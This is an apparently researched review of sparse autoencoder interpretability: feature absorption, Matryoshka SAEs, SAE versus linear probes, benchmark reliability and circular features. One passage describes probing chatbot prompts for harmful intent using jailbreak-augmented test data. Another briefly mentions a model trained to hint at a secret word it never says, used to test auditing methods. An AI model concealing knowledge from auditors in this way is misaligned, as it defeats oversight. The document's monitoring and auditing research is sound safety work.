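Chanin and colleagues gave the model lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word in the same format, and recorded the activation vector at that word. They trained a probe for each letter on 80 per cent of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. For each probe, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction, using SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from the public Gemma Scope collection. Usually one or two latents were clearly more similar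 to the probe than the others. Picking the latent that best predicted the labels instead gave nearly identical scores.

No SAE matched the probes' F1. The letter latents had high precision and low recall in sparse SAEs, and low precision and high recall in dense ones. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in later layers, but the best L0 depended on the letter. Rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs.

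Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents at layer 12. They also picked latents by their similarity to the probe, and averaged the results over the 26 letters:

| L0 | Precision | F1 | Letters for which the latent fires on at least half the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 8.9 |

In the sparsest of these SAEs, most letter latents fire on less than half of the tokens that start with their letter. In the densest, a typical letter latent fires on most of the tokens that start with each of about nine different letters.

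The model uses the letter latents, at least in part. Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for another letter to its usual level. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, this edit shifted the model's answer substantially towards the new letter on average, but it worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others.

### Why the S latent does not fire on "short"

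In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that begin with S. Its F1 is 0.81, and it fires on "snake", "soggy", "steam", "soccer" and "sax". It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it.

Latent 1085 fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction (5 × 0.12 = 0.60, against 0.52).

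Chanin and colleagues removed latents one at a time to test whether the model relies on this contribution. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Removing only the part of latent 1085 outside the S direction had no significant effect. The latent for "short" therefore supplies the information that the word begins with S.

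Chanin and colleagues use the term feature absorption for when a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent fires instead and includes the general direction. Someone reading the passages that activate latent 6510 would see only words beginning with S and have no reason to suspect that the latent misses some.

### Why training rewards absorption

Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for whatever else the model represents about "short". Both have length one and are at right angles. The activation vector for "short" is $f_1 + f_2$, and for simplicity it is just $f_1$ for any other S word. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the S direction the "short" latent takes over:

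$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

Here $e_1$ and $d_1$ are the encoder and decoder directions of the S latent, and $e_2$ and $d_2$ are those of the "short" latent. On the token "short", the S latent's activation is $1 - \delta$ and the other latent's is 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2,$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. Other S words are unaffected. If "short" makes up a share $p$ of all tokens and other S words a share $r$, the average sum of activations, which the L1 penalty charges for, is

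$$p\,(2 - \delta) + r.$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so the loss is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the S latent no longer fires on "short".

For a numerical example, suppose that 10 per cent of tokens begin with S and that "short" alone makes up 1 per cent. Write $f_1$ as (1, 0) and $f_2$ as (0, 1):

| | No absorption ($\delta = 0$) | Full absorption ($\delta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction of the S latent | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
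| Decoder direction of the "short" latent | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Activations of the two latents on "steam" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Activations of the two latents on "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per token, on average | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Recall of the S latent | 100% | 90% |

The S latent's precision stays at 100 per cent. If other common S words also get their own latents, its recall can drop much further without making the reconstruction worse.

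Absorption still lowers the total activation when every decoder direction must have length one, as many SAEs require. The decoder direction (1, 1) is then scaled down to length one, so the "short" latent has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, which is less than the total of 2 without absorption. Full absorption also lowers a penalty on the number of active latents. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for another latent, which can improve the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope, in SAEs with an L1 penalty that they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and in TopK SAEs on the Llama model.

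Absorption may also have causes other than this incentive. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links it to partial minima, points where training can settle and where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. In the paper's example, one latent responds to Border Collies and another to the other three dog breeds, so no single latent responds to all dogs.

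Absorption is not evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. In the example, the S direction is present at full strength in every S word, and a probe along (1, 0) would detect them all. The S latent also has a flat boundary, but it separates S words other than *short* from everything else.

### Measuring absorption

A concept can also be spread harmlessly over several latents. In an SAE at layer 0, one latent fires on words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on words beginning with a capital "L". Both have clear labels, and joining them with "or" recovers the letter. Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern, called feature splitting, for San Francisco. To allow for splitting, Chanin and colleagues kept adding latents to each letter's classifier as long as each new one raised F1 by more than 0.03, and treated all of these as the letter's main latents.

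They then looked at tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents fired. A token counted as absorbed if one other latent affected the model's spelling far more than the rest did and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the share of all correctly classified tokens that were absorbed. It was higher in wider and sparser SAEs and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

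This measure is probably too low, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter to the position where it writes its answer, so removing latents at the word changes little.

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, replaces the removal step with a calculation of how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. This change lets the test work at every layer, but the test no longer shows that the model uses the absorbing latent. A variant in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also counts partial absorption and extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

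Using thresholds from *SAEBench*, Zhang and colleagues measured absorption rates of 22 to 32 per cent in TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40. The rate was at most 2.4 per cent in TopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more, and at most 7.8 per cent in ReLU SAEs. But SAEs with poor letter latents can also have low rates. The sparsest ReLU SAEs had no proper latent for the letter, so there was nothing to absorb. In the TopK SAE with an L0 of 640, the letter latents had an average precision of only 0.16.

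### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

Since changing the width or sparsity only exchanges one kind of error for another, researchers have tried changing the loss. The best-known attempt is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Its latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions,

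$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. Bussmann and colleagues used five values of $m$, from 2,048 to 65,536.

The earlier example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. Without absorption, the smallest reconstruction of "short" is (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), a squared error of 1. With absorption, it is (0, 0), a squared error of 2. If both latents are in the first group, absorption does not increase the error, because every reconstruction can use both.

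At layer 12 and an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents but lets the number vary between tokens. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance, compared with 72 per cent for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

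The method also helped with a concept other than spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a separate latent for each name, but its general latent for female words still fired on both.

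Matryoshka SAEs also did well on two tests of whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. These results are weak evidence, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that both tests fail basic checks and advises against using them. The other scores in *SAEBench* are noisier than researchers had assumed. Noise probably doesn't explain a drop from 0.49 to 0.05, but it could explain small differences between competing remedies.

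Matryoshka training can also cause another error, called hedging. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), an SAE mixes correlated features when it is too narrow to give them separate latents, and the first groups of latents in a Matryoshka SAE act as narrow SAEs. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder direction, whereas absorption subtracts it. Giving the groups different weights in the loss can partly balance the two errors. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for inconsistency between samples and reports less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs on both Gemma 2 2B and an 8-billion-parameter model.

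### Latents for "the letter near the start"

Absorption explains why a letter latent misses words, but Zhang and colleagues found that many letter latents also fire on tokens that don't begin with their letter. They studied 36 SAEs from *SAEBench*, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with ReLU or TopK gates, three widths and six levels of sparsity. They ran 168,964 tokens through each SAE. For each letter, they took the most selective latent among those that fired on at least 70 per cent of the tokens beginning with that letter. They called it a match if at least 70 per cent of the tokens it fired on began with the letter.

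Only 5 per cent of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter produced a match. Most often, in 55 per cent of cases, the latent fired on almost all the tokens that start with the letter, but the total number of tokens it fired on was 2.7 times the number that start with the letter. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Choosing the latent with the best F1 instead did not raise the share of matches.

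The extra tokens tend to have the letter in second place. Depending on the letter, the latents fired on 25 to 90 per cent of such tokens, but on only 3 to 27 per cent of tokens without the letter in either of the first two places. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the learned concept as roughly "the letter near the start". Even this is approximate, since none of the simple descriptions they tried had an F1 above 0.65 over the whole vocabulary. For the B latent, a language model wrote a rule that scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample had fixed numbers of tokens from each group, so being too broad barely lowered a rule's score.

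The 5 per cent figure comes from 36 SAEs at layer 12, including very sparse and very dense ones that nobody would choose for this task, so it should not be read as a general rate for Gemma 2. Layer 3 is closer to the input, and its S latent has an F1 of 0.81. That score requires precision and recall of at least 0.68 each, so the latent would have counted as a match or come close.

Some misses come from the model rather than the autoencoder. The broad latents missed only about 3 per cent of the tokens beginning with their letter, mostly in words from languages other than English, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". The probe was right on only 36 per cent of the missed tokens, so the model seems to encode their first letter too weakly to separate them linearly.

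### Absorption between overlapping concepts

The derivation assumes that every instance of the specific concept is also an instance of the general one, as every "short" token starts with S. Zhang and colleagues found that this is often untrue. In a TopK SAE with 4,000 latents, the S latent missed 682 test tokens beginning with S, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56 per cent of the tokens it fires on begin with S. Other absorbing latents fire on a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause".

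Zhang and colleagues report that for 99.99 per cent of the 7,067 absorbing latents they found, the region where the latent fires neither lies inside the region where the letter latent fires nor contains it. This is limited evidence that the absorbing latents don't represent subsets of the words beginning with that letter, because absorption alone could produce the same result. A latent for "short" that had completely absorbed the S direction would fire only where the S latent does not, even though every "short" begins with S. The better evidence is that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire do not begin with the letter.

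Training can reward absorption in such cases too. Suppose the letter adds $a$ times a unit direction to the activation vector, each active latent costs $\lambda$, and a share $q$ of the specific latent's tokens begin with the letter. If that latent always adds $q$ times the letter's contribution, the added squared error averages $q(1-q)a^2$ over its tokens. Leaving the letter latent off saves $q\lambda$. Absorption therefore lowers the loss whenever

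$$\lambda > (1-q)\,a^2.$$

For "short", $q = 1$, so any penalty is enough. For the "st" latent, $q$ is 0.56, so the penalty has to exceed $0.44a^2$. The letter latent is worth activating by itself only if the penalty $\lambda$ is below $a^2$, so an SAE would learn the letter latent and still absorb the "st" words when $\lambda$ is between $0.44a^2$ and $a^2$.

Absorption is also spread across many latents. In a TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Joining one or two of them to the letter latent with "or" would therefore not repair it, and many of the absorbing latents would add words that begin with other letters.

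In TopK SAEs, a letter latent often misses a token because other latents have higher pre-activations. Zhang and colleagues examined tokens where a more specific latent fired and the letter latent did not. With $k = 20$, the letter latent's pre-activation was still positive on 85 to 96 per cent of them, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a random latent. Using the pre-activation could therefore recover many of the missed words, though it would also admit other words that TopK now excludes.

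Some evidence suggests that the same problem occurs beyond spelling. Zhang and colleagues compiled word lists, such as weekdays and months, and grouped them under broader headings, such as time. The latent for a list did not lie inside the latent for its group in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for random subsets of the same size. But they tested isolated words, so the results concern word meanings, not ideas that a model has to work out from a whole passage.

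## 113 classification tasks: latents against linear probes

First letters can be labeled perfectly, but they concern only spelling. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared latents with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, many of which concern meaning. The tasks range from easy ones, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room" or whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The team found no consistent benefit from SAEs, though they had hoped that a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to fit accidents in the training data.

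### How the comparison worked

The team ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the last token's activation vector at layer 20, where the ordinary classifiers did best. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each latent, they calculated its average activation on training examples with and without the concept. In a method called k-sparse probing, they kept the $k$ latents whose two averages differed most, in either direction, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to their activations. They used 16 latents for classifiers that would be easy to interpret and 128 for better performance. Several latents together can form a boundary with corners, so a good score from 16 latents does not by itself show that a concept is linearly separable.

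The baselines for the SAE probes were five methods that used the raw activation vectors: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, a nearest-neighbour method, XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and a small neural network. The last three can draw nonlinear boundaries, but plain logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

The team used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Reporting the best test score from each side would have given the side with more entries more chances to win by luck. They ran the procedure with the five ordinary methods alone and again with the SAE probes added. The difference is what a practitioner would gain by having SAE probes available.

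Only the test scores are evidence of linear separability. The training sets had at most 1,024 examples, and the activation vectors have about 3,500 entries, so by Cover's theorem a linear boundary could fit almost any labels on the training examples. The test sets had 1,945 examples on average and at least 100 each.

### Results under five conditions

| Condition | What the team varied | Result for SAE probes |
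|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent of examples had the concept | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels were wrong | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

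In the last two conditions, the validation data would have been a poor guide to the test data, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They repeated all but the last condition on Llama 3.1 8B, with similar results.

The quiver is slightly unfair to SAE probes when data are scarce. Several methods then often have perfect validation scores, and the team broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe, whether or not it was likely to do well on new examples. But the ordinary methods also won when the team compared them directly with SAE probes. Using layer 20 for every task may also have helped the ordinary methods, since a concept without a good latent at that layer could have one at another.

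An earlier post by Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, based on just over 60 tasks, was more favourable. SAE probes beat the best ordinary method 27 per cent of the time, and 35 per cent of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. When many of the training labels were wrong, they won on more than 60 per cent of the tasks. But a method that wins a quarter of the time is useful only if one can predict when it will win, which is what the quiver tests. The advantage with wrong labels disappeared in the later paper's average over 113 tasks.

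### The "living room" latent

The covariate shift tests included latent 122774 from the SAE with 131,000 latents, which has the description "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the test sentences into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one.

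Kantamneni and colleagues also considered whether the probe had relied on irrelevant latents. They had one language model describe the eight latents with the largest differences and another rank them by relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on French by 0.024, a small gain compared with the drop from English. The lowest-ranked latent, described as concerning laboratory equipment, scored 0.65 on the French sentences, slightly more than the living room latent, and the team did not find out why.

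Ordinary probes did much better on translated texts, according to the earlier post, so a direction learned from English examples still separated the concept to some extent in other languages. Kantamneni and Engels blame the SAEs' weaker results on their mostly English training data. They found the same problem with a latent for "control group", which had a perfect AUC in English but did not fire on the Spanish, German or French translations. Latents are not always this narrow, since the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fired in many languages.

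### High scores for the wrong concept

A single latent can also score well without detecting the concept in question. For each task, the team looked up the description of the latent that did best by itself:

| Task | AUC of the best latent | Automatic description of the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | Basketball teams and players |
| Whether a news story is fake | 0.968 | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations |
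| Whether a place is in Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Whether a headline dates from Obama's presidency | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |
| Three tasks about the topic of a news story | 0.988 to 0.991 | Mathematical or programming notation |

The same latent came first in all three news tasks, although each concerns a different topic. The team concluded that it was responding to text length. A near-perfect AUC, whether from a latent or from a probe on raw activations, is therefore evidence about news topics only if the examples and non-examples are otherwise alike. In the Italian case, by contrast, the latent does seem to fire on Italian things, and the description is wrong.

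### What a gap between probe and latent means

As in the spelling task, a probe that correctly classifies new examples supports linear separability. If each latent does worse on its own, the problem is in the dictionary, which may lack the concept's direction or split it among several latents, for example through absorption.

In his 2026 audit of *SAEBench*, Chanin applied the 113 tasks to a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent classified 76.3 per cent of examples correctly on average, and five latents classified 80.0 per cent.

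Using five latents instead of one raised accuracy by less than four percentage points, so the main problem doesn't seem to be that the dictionary splits each concept cleanly among a few latents. If each of five latents fired on a different fifth of a concept's examples and on nothing else, accuracy would rise from 60 to 100 per cent, given equal numbers of examples and non-examples. Some of the remaining errors must come from the tasks, since no method can identify front-page headlines reliably. The audit does not report scores for raw activations on the same tasks, which would show how large this share is.

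Two studies from 2026 make the full comparison outside text. Koriagin and colleagues trained probes to distinguish laughter from neutral speech in their text-to-speech model. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, studied a model that predicts proteins' three-dimensional structure. They tested whether its activations show that part of a protein belongs to a helix or a strand, two common shapes in folded protein chains.

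| Concept | Measure | Raw activations | All latents together | One latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter, layer 16 | AUC | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.929 |
| Laughter, layer 20 | AUC | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.695 |
| Protein helix | F1 | 0.85 | about 97% of the raw score | 0.73 |
| Protein strand | F1 | 0.82 | about 97% of the raw score | 0.51 |

In all four cases, the latents together preserve nearly all the information, but no single latent the teams tested does. This doesn't show that the SAE divided the concept into meaningful parts, because a probe that can combine thousands of latents could reconstruct many directions that the dictionary never represented separately.

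The laughter figures call for some caution. Koriagin and colleagues chose the single latent by its weight in the probe on all the latents, and the latent with the largest weight is not always the best one by itself. They also took the laughter and the neutral speech from different collections, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting which collection a recording came from.

Poor labels can also make a good probe or latent look bad. Jedryszek and colleagues first scored their helix probe against a database that records only shapes confirmed by experiment, and its F1 was 0.41. With labels for every part of the protein, its F1 was 0.85. About 90 per cent of the apparent false positives were real helices missing from the database.

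Their study also shows why a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses the probe's direction. The strand probe worked well on held-out proteins, with an F1 of 0.78, but adding its direction to the activations at any of 13 layers produced almost no additional strands. Adding the directions for helices and loose coils did change the predicted structure. The team suspects that the model computes strands from a separate set of activations for pairs of positions, which their edits did not reach.

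### Harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison in 2025 for detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20.

To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals, to some harmful requests. They turned others into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. A classifier that only noticed dangerous words would have failed on these. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless variants that had not appeared in training.

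A linear probe on raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. No single latent could fit even the training set. A probe on five latents came close to the linear probe on prompts like those in training, and one on about 20 could fit the training set, but all of the SAE probes did worse than the linear probe on the new kinds. The team had predicted that the SAE probes would do better there. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

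They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector. On familiar examples, its AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original vectors, but on the new kinds of prompt, where the probe had to generalise, it was 0.048 lower. The reconstruction includes the contributions of all active latents, so the SAE had lost some information about harmful intent.

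The result is strong evidence that harmful intent is linearly separable in this model, at least as these datasets define it. It is less clear why the latents did poorly. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of reasons: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, and the latents for misleading patterns may be as good as those for the real ones. Because of this and similar results elsewhere, the team lowered the priority of basic SAE research.

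Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the probe. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Neel Nanda, a co-author, replied that he would have been satisfied if the latents had come close to the probe. He took the size of the gap to mean that the SAE had not found the right concept, either because the SAE was poor or because the model has no concept of harmful intent.

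A commenter in the same discussion gave a more concrete version of the second possibility, in which the model might have its own concept that nearly coincides with what people call harmful intent. A latent that captured the model's concept exactly would then make some mistakes by human labels, while a probe trained on those labels could fit them. Those mistakes would be evidence against the claim that a single latent captures the human concept, but not against the SAE as a description of the model.

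### A favourable result from Anthropic

In October 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that classifiers built on latents slightly outperformed those built on raw activations. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the study used a single artificial dataset about biological weapons. It recorded each latent's highest activation in the prompt, so the classifier could use evidence from every token.

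The study also took the highest value of each entry of the raw activations over all tokens. This makes sense for a latent, which is supposed to represent one thing, but little sense for a single entry of the residual stream. A concept's direction usually involves many entries, and their highest values may come from different tokens.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried both versions on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of tasks. Taking the highest activation over all tokens raised this to 19.6 per cent. The team then gave the ordinary side a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to,

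$$\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}},$$

where $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, and training sets both $q$ and $v$. When each side could choose between using the last token and using the whole prompt, the SAE probes won on 8.7 per cent of tasks. Most of their advantage had come from the weak alternative. Anthropic's dataset may be one on which SAEs really do better, but Kantamneni and colleagues did not have access to it.

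### AxBench: detecting and steering

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tests whether a method can both detect a concept and steer a model towards it. According to its title, simple baselines outperform SAEs. Chanin reports that steering with SAEs did worse than both prompting and adding the difference between two average activation vectors.

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) used ten of the benchmark's concepts to test HARP, an AI agent that analyses activations without training a dictionary. For each concept, the agent writes 25 sentences in closely matched pairs, with and without the concept. It subtracts the average activation vector of one group from that of the other to get a direction, then scores a text by the largest dot product between that direction and any token's activation vector.

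| Method | Detection AUC, all non-examples | Detection AUC, closely related non-examples | Steering, overall | Steering, relevance to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP's direction | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| SAE latent | 0.704 | 0.693 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The overall steering score combines ratings for relevance to the concept, relevance to the user's instruction and fluency, and a very low rating on any one of them pulls down the whole score. Steering with the latents sometimes produced text about the concept, but that text was almost never coherent.

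AxBench takes each concept from the automatic description of an SAE latent and scores the SAE using the same latent. This should favour the SAE unless the description is wrong, in which case the test texts express something the latent does not represent. Wrong descriptions may therefore explain part of the gap. Either way, the latent does not reliably detect what its label names, while a single direction detects it much better. The figures for closely related non-examples are less certain because there were only two to eight per concept.

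### Which benchmark scores to trust

Most of the evidence about whether SAEs are improving comes from *SAEBench*. Chanin audited six of its tests by repeating each one on the same SAE with different random seeds, checking whether scores rose as SAEs trained, and comparing scores with the truth on artificial data built from known directions.

| Test | Average score | Smallest difference that single runs can establish |
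|---|---|---|
| 113 tasks, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| 113 tasks, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Original version with 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Original version with 5 datasets, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two are the concept-removal tests that Chanin advises against. At some settings, SAEs scored lower on both tests the longer they trained. On the artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Scores on targeted probe perturbation, at its usual setting, were almost uncorrelated with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions (rank correlation −0.03).

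Chanin found k-sparse probing on the 113 tasks to be the most reliable test. On artificial tasks of the same kind, scores tended to be higher for SAEs whose decoder directions were closer to the true ones, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs could be expected to learn. But good SAEs are hard to tell apart even with this test. With 16 latents, nearly all the SAEs were over 99 per cent accurate on the simplest artificial tasks, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar sparse probing results for trained and random dictionaries, so high scores may not even require training.

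Small improvements from new SAE designs are hard to verify. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only seven of 34 scores differed clearly between them. Four of those seven measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations, which is weak evidence about concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing scores that was not statistically significant.

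### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in 2025 that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts and should not be judged by how well they detect known ones. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept, whereas an SAE produces candidate concepts without labels.

The best evidence for this comes from some of the studies that found latents to be poor detectors. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the probes, so the linear probe's excellent score depends partly on what they learned from the SAE.

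Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. The latent that best separated the two groups fired mainly on punctuation, because ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent seemed to fire on errors in sentences labelled grammatical. The team had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for a quarter of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority verdict considerably more often than a probe trained on the original labels did.

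The team later found that they could have discovered these problems without an SAE. When they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too was most active on punctuation, and the grammar probe also pointed to mislabelled sentences. The SAE was still more convenient because descriptions of its latents were already online. It can also reveal several patterns in a dataset at once, whereas a probe combines them in one direction.

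Jedryszek and colleagues recommend SAEs for this purpose in biology. They cite a companion study in which latents from the protein model matched functional patterns missing from the standard database, including one in a family of enzymes. They add that these findings need independent confirmation, because the best of many latents can match a rare concept by chance.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested discovery directly, and the SAE did worse there too. Each method had to identify a passage's five main concepts from its average activation vector, without the text. HARP searched a database of 26 million activations for similar vectors and identified concepts from the texts they came from. It covered about 1.9 times as much of the passages' content as the SAE did. Two features of the comparison may have hurt the SAE. SAEs are trained on the activations of single tokens, so an average over a whole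 passage is an unusual input. The team also added legal documents to HARP's database after HARP did poorly on summaries of bills, and an SAE can't be extended that way without retraining.

In a second test, the task was to identify a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. The SAE led to the word or a closely related one in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for HARP and 80 per cent for a language model trained to answer questions about activations. SAEs can therefore help uncover something that nobody has labelled, but the other two methods worked better in this test.

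Researchers disagree about how much this should count. Nanda thinks most good applications of SAEs are in discovery, but is unsure whether discovery should be the field's main focus. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the researcher agarriga considers the backlash an overcorrection because a good portion of latents are interpretable. He admits, however, that SAEs did not help at all in his own research.

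Marks sees more value in a third use, controlling what a classifier relies on when no labels exist for the unwanted concept. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They used the latents' descriptions to find those related to gender and removed them, without needing any examples labelled for gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks still expects the method to be useful for concepts that cannot be deleted word by word, but says the simpler solution makes him less confident.

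## Days of the week: concepts that form a circle or a curve

The 113 tasks all had yes-or-no answers, but many concepts have several ordered values. For example, Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, and the week starts again after Sunday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to show that some language models place the days of the week around a circle. No single latent describes the circle, although each day can still have its own latent.

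### Finding circles with an SAE

The search groups latents with similar decoder directions, which should bring together the latents that represent a circle. Two latents could span the circle's plane, but both would have to fire on almost every example. The sparsity penalty instead favours many latents that point in different directions within the plane, each firing on only some examples, so neighbouring latents have similar decoder directions.

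Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they reconstructed the activations from its latents alone and plotted the result along the main directions of variation. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye and found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found circles for the days and months again, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. They found no other clear cases there and could not say whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

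### When a feature needs two dimensions

A circular plot does not prove that a feature needs both dimensions. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent,

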